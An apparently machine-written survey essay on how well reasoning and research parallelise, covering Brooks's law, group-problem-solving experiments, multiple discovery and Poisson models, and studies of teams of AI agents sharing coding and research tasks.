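The bits-per-second figure has a more basic weakness as a guide to dividing up thought, because it measures results and not steps. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about five bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second, but may have examined dozens of positions. A low rate also doesn't show that the work was serial, since a thousand people could work in parallel for a year on a question and answer only yes or no. The evidence that people pursue one line of thought at a time comes from the two-signal experiments and from studies of tasks such as chess, and it would be just as strong if the rate were a hundred bits per second.

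### A limit of brains or a limit of problems

In the two-signal experiment, neither task depends on the other's result. The work in the earlier example is 1,000 ms, but if both signals arrive together, the span is 500 ms. One person takes 700 ms because both choices must go through the same stage, while two people with one signal each would take 500 ms. The bottleneck therefore limits how many workers one brain can supply.

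In Sackur and Dehaene's arithmetic task, by contrast, the comparison depends on the result of the addition, so a second person could help only by guessing that result. Starting the comparison early didn't help the participants, and it wouldn't help a brain without a bottleneck. The same is true of inherently serial problems on a larger scale.

Watching a person think doesn't show which kind of limit applies, because both produce one step after another. As with a language model's written reasoning, some of those steps may not depend on each other. A chess player who considers three opening moves in turn could instead divide them among three players, each taking one. Analyzing a single line is harder to divide, because the best reply depends on the position the previous move created.

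## How far human research can be divided among people

Three chess players who divide the possible moves between them are unlikely to reach a decision three times as fast as one player. They still have to work through each line in order, they spend time telling one another what they have found, and they may choose a worse move than the best one any of them saw. Research teams likewise lose effort to steps that must wait for earlier ones, to coordination, and to poor combination of results. Studies of software projects, laboratory groups and published papers mostly measure the total loss, so none of them gives a serial fraction for research.

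### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s and later wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about software teams. Its best-known claim is Brooks's law, which *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) quotes as "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers take time from the people who train them, and some tasks can't start until others finish. Communication also grows faster than the team, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs who can talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

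Suppose every pair of people on a team spends half an hour a week coordinating, and everyone works 40 hours. Ten people then have 35.5 hours each for their own tasks, or 355 in total. Forty people have only 20.5 hours each, or 820 in total, which is the most a team of any size can reach. Eighty people have half an hour each, so together they get as much done as one person working alone.

Few organizations work like this, because most pairs don't need to talk. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 450 pairs within teams and 45 between leaders, a tenth of the original number. An ordinary member spends 4.5 hours a week on coordination and a leader spends nine. The arrangement depends on modular design, in which the teams agree early on how their parts will fit together and can then change the inside of a part without consulting the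 other teams. It works less well in research, where one team's result may change what another team should do, and the news has to pass through two leaders.

### What software records show

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tested Brooks's law on 201 GitHub projects with more than 100,000 developers and the whole range of team sizes. Output per person fell strongly as teams grew. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated the analysis on ten of the projects with four different data-extraction programs. All four showed the same decline, but its size depended heavily on the measure of output. The table converts the slopes they report into the change in a team's total output when it has ten times as many people.

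| Measure of output | Total output, original data for the ten projects | Total output, four new extractions |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes to the code | 3.5 times | 2.9 to 3.5 times |
| Functions | 3.0 times | 1.1 to 1.3 times |
| Estimated mental effort of the changes | 4.5 times | 0.6 to 0.9 times |

Even the steadiest of these measures doesn't fit a fixed serial fraction. If total output grows roughly as the square root of team size, ten people produce 3.2 times as much as one, and Amdahl's formula gives a serial fraction of 24% of the time one worker would take. A hundred people produce ten times as much as one, which gives 9%.

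Some of the decline in average output may occur even if nobody slows anyone else down. According to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, a small core team can write up to 90% of an open-source project's code, while many others contribute once and leave. If five core members make 100 changes each and 95 others make one each, average output falls from 100 changes to about six.

*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* argues that total output grows faster than the team. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another study with the same result. That study covered only projects with fewer than 20 contributors, and the advantage began to fade above ten, so both sides could be right about teams of different sizes. Gote and colleagues suspect that poor data also contributes to the disagreement. By their count, at least 96.4% of GitHub repositories are unsuitable for studying teamwork, mostly because they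 are personal, inactive or very small.

### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the problem of who joins which team by assigning people at random. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people assigned students to rooms, trying to maximize the students' overall satisfaction while obeying rules about who could live near whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. To measure skill, the researchers first had 1,200 people solve puzzles alone. They then compared 196 groups of three, whose members could chat and move different students at the same time, with 234 people working alone.

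Groups solved the hardest puzzles faster than a randomly chosen individual, but not the easy ones. On the hardest puzzles, they were about as fast as the fastest of three individuals, judged by those individuals' earlier results. The groups' solutions were better on average than a random individual's but slightly worse than those of the highest scorer of three.

Almaatouq and colleagues also report that groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on the hardest puzzles. But they define efficiency as score divided by time taken, which counts a group as one worker. If a group of three takes as long as its fastest member would have taken alone, it uses three times as many person-minutes, and a manager who already knew who was fastest would have saved no time by adding the other two.

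The records of every move show that groups found their best solution to hard puzzles sooner than individuals did. At every level of difficulty, though, groups spent extra time exploring after they had found it and then agreeing to submit an answer. This overhead stayed roughly constant as the puzzles got harder, much as Gustafson assumed the serial part of a job would as the job grew. Even the hardest puzzles took only about six minutes, so the pattern may not hold for a project lasting months. Groups also combined their results badly. About 14% of the time, they failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

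Other tasks give people even less reason to team up. Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2023), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, found that people working in pairs on a citizen-science task lost more speed and efficiency to coordination than they gained from having a partner, even an expertly trained one. Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, combined people's answers without any conversation, using problems that were about equally hard to solve but differed in how easily people could check an answer. When correct answers were hard to recognize, adding people could make a group's decision worse. A larger research team has the same difficulty if it produces more ideas than it can evaluate.

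### Too much contact

Sharing results promptly avoids wasted work, but it can make everyone settle on the same mediocre answer. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities, with 17 attempts each.

| When members saw one another's routes | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
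|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |
| Every third attempt | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| After every attempt | 33.3% | 21.4 |

The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the groups with occasional contact also had better routes on average than those with none. The advantage of occasional contact depended on people trying different things while apart. It disappeared when participants could save their best route and return to it, because they explored less.

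Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found a stronger effect among 180 data scientists who were choosing variables for statistical models. In half of the groups, each person saw the group's four best models, while in the rest each person saw only the models of four neighbours. After one round, the average model was 69% better in the fully connected groups than in the others. But by the end of 15 rounds, the groups with fewer connections had found a better model in all eight trials. They found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected groups never did. Both kinds of group tried new models equally often, but people in the fully connected groups had copied the same early leading model and were all trying models similar to it.

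Participants in that experiment could see and copy a model but couldn't discuss how to improve it. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated both kinds of contact. Sparse connections gave better results when the simulated workers mostly copied, but connecting everyone worked better when they mostly used one another's skills to notice options they would have missed. This difference could explain why earlier studies disagree, although a simulation can't show that it does. The results suggest that scientists should share expertise early but delay showing one another half-finished answers.

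### Large and small research teams

Real research teams are harder to compare because they choose their own members and problems. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 24 million papers from 1954 to 2014. As *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) summarizes their conclusion, large teams tend to work on established problems, while small ones are better at finding new directions. They used the disruption index,

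D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. The index is high if later scientists cite the new paper instead of the older work it built on.

A longer reference list can lower a paper's disruption score (D) even when the discovery is the same. Suppose 30 later papers cite only the paper (F), 20 cite both the paper and at least one of its references (B), and 50 cite only its references (R). D is then (30 − 20)/100, or 0.1. If the paper had listed more references, ten of the 30 might also have cited one of the added references, and another 100 papers might have cited only the references. D would then be (20 − 30)/200, or −0.05. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that the link between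 team size and disruption was very small and became positive for teams of eight or more coauthors.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers, which cite more, until every team size had about the same number. Disruption then rose with team size. They also calculated the disruption index against one reference at a time and averaged the results. This version averaged 0.19 for single authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It scored a prize-winning or otherwise celebrated paper above a random ordinary one 94–98% of the time, depending on the list of celebrated papers, while the usual index did so only 26–79% of the time.

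This is good evidence that the original result came largely from the measure. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, since large teams may have more money or choose different topics. Their scores are also per paper, not per person. Ten scientists who write one paper with a score of 0.25 might instead have written ten papers with an average score of 0.19. Neither index measures how long the work took.

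In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of a blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear in large sets of points on a many-dimensional grid. Akçakır and colleagues recount that the contributors ranged from high-school teachers to a fellow Fields medalist. After six weeks and nearly 1,000 comments, Gowers announced that they had found a proof, which they published under the name D.H.J. Polymath. Gowers had failed to find one alone, so the project shows that an open group can solve a problem that defeated one expert. But nobody can calculate a speedup from it, because there is no solo time to compare with the six weeks.

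### Paying for speed

In a 1962 book on weapons development, Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer argued that a project can usually finish sooner if its managers are willing to spend more. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) lists three ways to shorten a project by spending more. Managers can add staff, with diminishing returns. They can also start a stage before the previous one has provided all the useful information, or pursue several approaches at once in case some fail.

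Scherer illustrates the last method with Richard Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months; otherwise, the design needs $100 million and 50 months. The cheapest plan in the table is to build up to three prototypes one after another, stopping at the first good one. The figures for building three, four and five prototypes at once follow from the same assumptions.

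| Plan | Average cost | Average time | Price of each month saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $0.5 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.6 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.8 million |

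Building more prototypes cannot bring the total below 40 months, because even a good design has to go through both stages. Building prototypes one at a time would become more attractive if each failure taught the engineers something about the next design.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. In Peck and Scherer's diagram, working faster does lower the cost up to a point, because a slow project pays its overheads for longer, but any further speed raises the cost.

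The programme to build the atomic bomb used both parallel routes and overlapping stages. US officials first backed five ways of producing the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. According to Scherer, the apparent ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so backing only one would have been risky. Crews also started building a huge uranium plant at Oak Ridge before chemists had a satisfactory material for its filters, and physicists designed bombs while the factories were still going up.

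Some steps still had to wait for others. Physicists couldn't measure the properties of reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some. When they measured it in 1944, they learned that the simpler of their two bomb designs wouldn't work with it, which meant that much of their work on a plutonium version of that design had been wasted. They also couldn't fully test the other design until the reactors had produced enough plutonium for a bomb.

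### Whether new concepts can be hurried

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks some research can hardly be sped up at all. Soares's example is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *a note about differential technological development*, Soares imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research, with 900 in separate five-year pieces and 100 in four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. The work is then 1,000 person-years and the span 25 years, so the average parallelism is 40. Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and a forty-first would save no time.

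Soares expects studies of how existing AI systems behave to divide easily, because many people can make observations at once. Soares thinks conceptual work is harder to divide, because somebody first has to find the right way to think about the problem, and compares it with general relativity, which took Einstein years of concentrated thought. A field may need a new generation of researchers who learn the previous generation's flawed concepts well enough to replace them. If that has to happen three times, hiring more people in the last five years before powerful AI arrives won't help. Soares concludes that alignment researchers shouldn't speed up its arrival in exchange for more of the work that divides easily.

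One commenter replies that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering divides much better, as rapid wartime progress shows. The counterargument is that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers become useful only once somebody has found the framework. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, since chemists had discovered nuclear fission and physicists had explained it before the crash programme began. Another commenter doubts that a complete theory is necessary, because practical methods might be good enough to align each generation of AI systems, which could then help align the next.

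The 25 years in Soares's model is an assumption that is hard to confirm from the history of science. Einstein's time is only how long one person took on one route, including the wrong turns. More people trying different approaches would probably have shortened the delay if part of it came from waiting for a lucky idea, but they wouldn't have helped much if each idea depended on the one before.

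## What simultaneous discovery says about duplicated research

Adding researchers achieves little if they keep finding the same things. Sociologists call it multiple discovery when two or more people or groups independently make the same finding, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did with calculus and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace did with evolution by natural selection. If this happens all the time, most discoveries needed only one of their discoverers, and much of the parallel effort in science is redundant.

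### Merton's claim and the chance model

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 multiple discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton later gathered 264. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton pointed out that writers had been noticing the same pattern independently for at least a century and a half, so the idea was itself a multiple discovery. His 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, makes the stronger claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once are "the residual cases".

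But chance alone can also produce multiples. Suppose 100 scientists could each find a certain idea, and each has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. On average one of them finds it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that exactly one does is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. When many people each have a small chance, the Poisson formula gives almost the same figures:

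P(k discoverers) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

Here μ is the average number of discoverers per idea. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) applies the model to theorems. It measures time from when somebody first thinks of the conjecture, and treats each proof by an isolated researcher as a random arrival.

| Average discoverers per idea (μ) | Nobody finds it | One finds it | Two or more find it | Multiples as a share of ideas found |
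|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 30.3% | 9.0% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 41.8% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 84.3% |

If ideas have one discoverer each on average, multiple discoveries are common, yet more than a third of the ideas are never found. Frequent multiple discoveries therefore don't show that discoveries are inevitable.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this model on the historical lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. In a 1978 study, summarized in *Abstracts 1-199*, the Poisson formula predicted almost all the variation in the counts. The ratio of triple to double discoveries gives an estimate of μ, which in turn gives the share of ideas that nobody found. Simonton inferred that a large proportion of possible discoveries had failed to happen. That inference is less secure than the formula's fit, because it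 assumes that the missed ideas were about as easy to find as the others. In a second study, of 579 multiples, chance explained the data better than either the spirit of the times or individual genius.

### How common multiples are

A list of famous cases can't show how common multiples are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. If a field published a million findings and 2.5% of them were multiples, a historian could collect 25,000 examples even though 97.5% of the findings had a single discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together studies that try to count both multiples and single discoveries.

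In 1966 Hagstrom asked 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever published their discovery before they did. According to *Competition in Science* (1974), more than 60% said yes, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that these projects were half finished on average, which implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. This is compatible with the first result, because someone who does 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of losing out at least once.

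Structural biology has better records because its researchers normally deposit each protein structure they work out in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. The deposits therefore show when two teams did similar work without seeing each other's results. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses them to identify races between teams. Clancy, citing a 2020 version of the study, reports that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Painter and colleagues examined technical terms that entered evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and appeared again in a later year. They found that 5.6% of these terms appeared in more than one paper in their first year, but this figure may include pairs of papers by the same author.

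Other methods give much lower figures. Bikard's *Idea Twins* describes an automatic search for simultaneous discoveries, which looks for pairs of papers that later papers often cite together in the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, so fewer than 0.1% of the papers belong to a pair. But the search can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. If only one paper in 100 could meet these conditions, the rate among those would be several percent.

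Until 2013, when two applicants claimed the same invention, the US patent office held a special proceeding to decide who had invented it first. Clancy compares 1,329 such decisions with the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, a rate of 0.02%. Later reinvention seems to be more common. Within about ten years, examiners cited 14% of a large sample of patents as grounds for rejecting a newer application, although often only part of the newer claim overlapped. Clancy estimates that at most about 8% of the patents had been fully reinvented, and some of those may have been copied.

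If 2 or 3% is about right, published duplication wastes very little of today's research. That might not hold with many more researchers. In the table above, μ = 0.05 gives a rate of 2.5%. Doubling the number of researchers working on the same set of ideas would multiply the number of different ideas found by 1.95, so little would be lost. With 100 times as many researchers, μ would be 5, and they would find only about 20 times as many different ideas. Duplication is one reason economists expect research to speed up by less than the increase in researchers. The loss would be smaller if the larger workforce also opened up new problems.

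### Important ideas attract more people

The number of teams pursuing an idea also varies widely around the average. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work on it. The proteins with the highest predictions drew far more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17 for the others.

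Clancy uses the rates to estimate what would happen if a researcher abandoned an idea. If somebody else has a constant chance p of publishing it each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after t years is (1 − p)ᵗ.

| Chance of rediscovery per year | Still unfound after 10 years | Still unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |

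If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3% chance of being found each year, it will more likely than not remain unfound for 20 years. If an important idea has a 10% chance each year, somebody will very likely find it in that time. These chances could rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field moves on to other questions.

An average rediscovery rate is misleading when it combines popular and obscure ideas. Suppose 10% of ideas are popular and have a 16% chance of rediscovery each year, while the other 90% have a 1% chance. The average is 2.5%. If every idea had that chance, 60% would still not have been rediscovered after 20 years. In the mixed case, 74% would not have been, because most rediscoveries are of the popular ideas, and nearly all of those ideas have been rediscovered by then. A historian who looked only at the popular ideas would find that nearly all of them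 were multiple discoveries.

Clancy concludes that there is plenty of redundancy in science's central discoveries but not in its more peripheral ones. The discoveries most vulnerable to being missed are those that prove important but didn't look promising beforehand, because few people were trying to make them.

### Counting breakthroughs by what they replace

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for multiple discoveries among breakthrough papers. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a disruption index above 0.2, a sign that a paper has replaced earlier work. They then counted papers with the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries, on the theory that these papers had replaced the same older idea. For example, papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both count as replacing Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on undecidable statements.

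The sizes of these groups had a longer tail than the Poisson formula predicts. With an average of one discoverer per idea, the formula gives an idea ten discoverers only about once in ten million. Li, Lin and Wu found the same kind of tail in Merton's list, in Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples and in data on proteins. Simonton's good fit to Merton's list may still be right, because a formula can predict the common doubles and triples well and fail for the rare large groups. A mixture of popular and obscure ideas would produce a long tail even if chance determined who found each one. The tail is therefore weak evidence for Li, Lin and Wu's conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable.

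Another problem is that papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery. One of Li, Lin and Wu's examples is the paper reporting the 1995 discovery of a planet orbiting a Sun-like star, and its most-cited reference is a survey of double stars. A breakthrough about how double stars form could have the same top reference but would be a different discovery. Li, Lin and Wu show that highly disruptive papers share a research field with their top reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs, but these fields are as broad as molecular biology. More papers also build on a famous reference, so the group of papers displacing it will tend to be larger whether or not they found the same thing.

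A shared reference also doesn't show that the work was independent. Li, Lin and Wu treat the 1953 papers on DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as two discoveries of the double helix, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results.

The disruption score can also hide real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) gives the example of Peter Higgs, whose 1964 paper on why particles have mass cited a paper by François Englert and Robert Brout with the same idea. Because later physicists often cited both papers, that one citation lowered the score of Higgs's paper from 0.28 to −0.27, well below the cut-off Li, Lin and Wu used.

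Kim and colleagues instead trained a model to find pairs of physics papers from the same year that later papers used in similar ways. Of the 80 highly cited papers from these pairs that they checked by hand, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers, and 16 were neither. Someone therefore still has to read the papers the model finds to tell which are simultaneous discoveries.

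### Whether duplicated effort is wasted

Papers that report the same discovery are only part of the duplicated work. If ten teams study a problem and nine give up when the first one publishes, the published record contains a single discovery. In structural biology most of the losing teams publish anyway, and Hill and Stein found that their papers receive 21% fewer citations. In fields where the second paper is worth less, more of the duplicated work may go unpublished.

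Merton noticed that missing records of failed attempts also weaken the case for cutting duplication, because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried. Suppose ten teams work on the same problem in trial parallelism, each with an independent 20% chance of solving it within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and the chance that two or more do is 62%. A funding agency that saw two solutions might call the second one duplication and decide that one team would have been enough. But a single team would have had only a 20% chance of success, and five teams 67%.

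Each added team helps less than the one before, and going from 10 teams to 20 raises the chance of a solution only from 89% to 99%. Merton accepted that duplication could be wasteful on routine problems, which almost anyone competent will solve once they try. For harder problems, he wanted to know how many independent efforts would make a solution likely, and at what point another would add almost nothing, but he had no way to calculate this.

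A second discovery can also be useful after the first. Merton argued that it helps to confirm the result, although scientists sometimes make the same mistake independently. It also makes other scientists more likely to notice the finding. Many published discoveries had no effect until somebody made them again.

However, competition can lower the quality of the work that needs confirming. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model scientists who choose between improving a project and publishing before a rival does. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them most and do them worst. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that papers that come second are 24% less likely to become highly cited, which gives scientists a reason to hurry. Two independent results are better evidence than one, but two careful teams working on different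 proteins might have produced more knowledge than two hurried teams working on the same one.

### Scientists cut off from one another

Researchers also usually check whether someone has already done a project before they start it, so a low rate of multiples partly reflects good communication. Clancy describes a natural experiment from around 2000, when the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. The earlier disclosure reduced the number of later applications that conflicted with pending ones by only 5 to 15%.

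If each stage of knowledge led everyone to the same next discoveries, two groups that couldn't communicate would largely repeat each other's work. The First World War provides a partial test. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and that the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Paper titles from the two sides became less similar with each year of the war, and stopped diverging when communication resumed. But the war also gave scientists different practical problems to work on, so isolation may not explain all of the difference.

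The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Andrey Kolmogorov's school in Moscow, whose students included Vladimir Arnold, developed areas of mathematics that Americans had hardly studied. When contact improved, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had been a dead end for 20 years and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such questions. Borjas and Doran also found that Americans cited Soviet papers much more often after the separation ended.

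These cases suggest that the two groups together produced considerably more than either would have alone, but they don't show how many of the most important discoveries both groups made. Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics had no obvious dramatic effect on the total number of papers or their citations. Perhaps the best ideas had already crossed the border, or mathematicians on both sides had found them. Clancy suggests checking how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers unknown in the West had an American counterpart.

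### Identical copies of one AI

The chance model assumes that researchers succeed or fail independently. Human scientists come close to this only because they have different teachers, knowledge and habits. Copies of one AI model would have the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots, even if random choices made their answers differ.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model can't solve a problem at all, and otherwise each copy has a 40% chance of solving it. A single copy then succeeds 20% of the time, like one of the ten human teams. But ten copies succeed only about 50% of the time, compared with 89% for the ten teams, and adding more copies can't raise the rate above 50%. Agreement between copies would also be weaker confirmation than agreement between independent scientists, because the copies might all make the same mistake.

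Copies would be easier to coordinate, though. A developer could assign each one a different problem and give it the others' unfinished results, which human rivals often keep secret. The copies wouldn't need to race for credit either, although competing companies could still duplicate one another's research. Isolation would probably produce less variety than it did in the Cold War, because the copies would all start with the same education. A developer might have to train some of them differently to get the equivalent of Kolmogorov's school. Researchers can measure how far the ideas of existing AI agents overlap.

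## What happens when many AI agents share a task

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as editing a file or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next one. When several agents share a task, a lead agent usually divides it among workers and merges their results. Each worker has its own context, the text it can read, so it has access to the others' findings only when it receives a message or looks at their files. This resembles a single model branching its reasoning, but workers can run for hours and overwrite one another's files.

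Agents that share a task can lose time at every stage. Suppose a programming job consists of eight parts that take 240 minutes in total, followed by a 15-minute test of the whole program. One agent finishes in 255 minutes. Eight agents working on equal parts would finish in 45 minutes, a speedup of 5.7. But planning the division takes ten minutes, the longest part takes 45 minutes instead of the average 30, and merging takes another ten because two agents have changed the same file. With the test, the team finishes in 80 minutes, a speedup of only 3.2.

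The lead can also become a bottleneck, as the parent thread did in the fork-join version of the Sudoku experiment by Liu, Arora and colleagues.

### One agent or several on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table shows average success rates for single agents, workers under a lead, and separate workers whose answers a program simply joined.

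| Task | One agent | Lead with workers | Separate workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read a company's filings while another follows the news about its regulators and a third assesses its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent can look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object. When teams of agents did this, they assigned the recipe to one worker and the inventory to another, though every worker could already see the inventory, and only the third worker did anything necessary.

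These are success rates on a fixed, shared budget of 4,800 tokens, not finishing times. Messages leave little of that budget for the work itself, so a larger one might reduce the losses. But the number of turns suggests the teams weren't fast either. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a lead with workers took 27.7. A curve Kim and colleagues fitted to their data gives about 157 turns for a team of ten. Even if all ten worked in parallel the whole time, each would take about 16 turns, more than twice as many as an agent working alone.

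Kim and colleagues also used the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for separate workers and 4.4 for teams with a lead, which can catch a worker's mistake before combining the results. On average, the teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, so the factor of 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

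Teams mostly stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. (Office tasks were an exception, since workers who debated as equals reached 66%.) A simple model in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) offers one possible reason. Suppose each round of debate corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. Agents that start at 50% accuracy rise to 55%, but agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. With more rounds, both groups approach 67%, or 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1).

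Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also examined nine studies of agent teams and found that many of the reported gains came from comparing teams with a weak baseline. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one quick answer from a single model, but in 53 of these it did no better than a baseline that sampled several answers. Against baselines with several samples or a matched budget, teams scored about four percentage points lower on average. If five agents debate a question by answering it, reading one another's answers and answering again, they use as many tokens as 20 separate attempts, assuming the question is as long as an answer.

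*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require linking several facts. Given the same number of thinking tokens, one agent did at least as well as a team in all three model families tested. When every agent has read the same question, messages can't add information, although they can prompt useful thinking. Messages can help more when each agent holds different evidence, but in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test of that case, a debating team using an open model still scored below chance.

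### Sixteen agents write a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes an experiment from early 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor, though on one of them it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step.

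The team had no lead. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small file in a shared folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Agents often changed the same code, but they usually resolved the conflicts themselves. Every session started with an empty context, so the agents spent a lot of time finding out what the others had done. They read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote.

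At first the work was easy to divide, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent moved on to a different small open-source program. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which either worked as a whole or didn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so at this stage they were no better than one agent.

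Carlini made the work divisible among the agents again by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, an agent could switch some of those files to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let different agents find different bugs in different files. Later they also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

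As with the running totals, a different method made it possible to work in parallel. But here a person found the method, and it required a working compiler to compare with, which a team writing the first compiler for a new language wouldn't have. The experiment also can't be used to calculate a speedup, because Carlini didn't have a single agent write the same compiler.

### Adding agents to a research problem

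Machine-learning research offers a more direct test, because a program can score each attempt. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran teams of up to eight agents for 72 hours on 30 past data-science competitions. Each agent had its own graphics processor (GPU) and could build on the others' best solutions. The table shows the average percentage of human entrants each team would have beaten.

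| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

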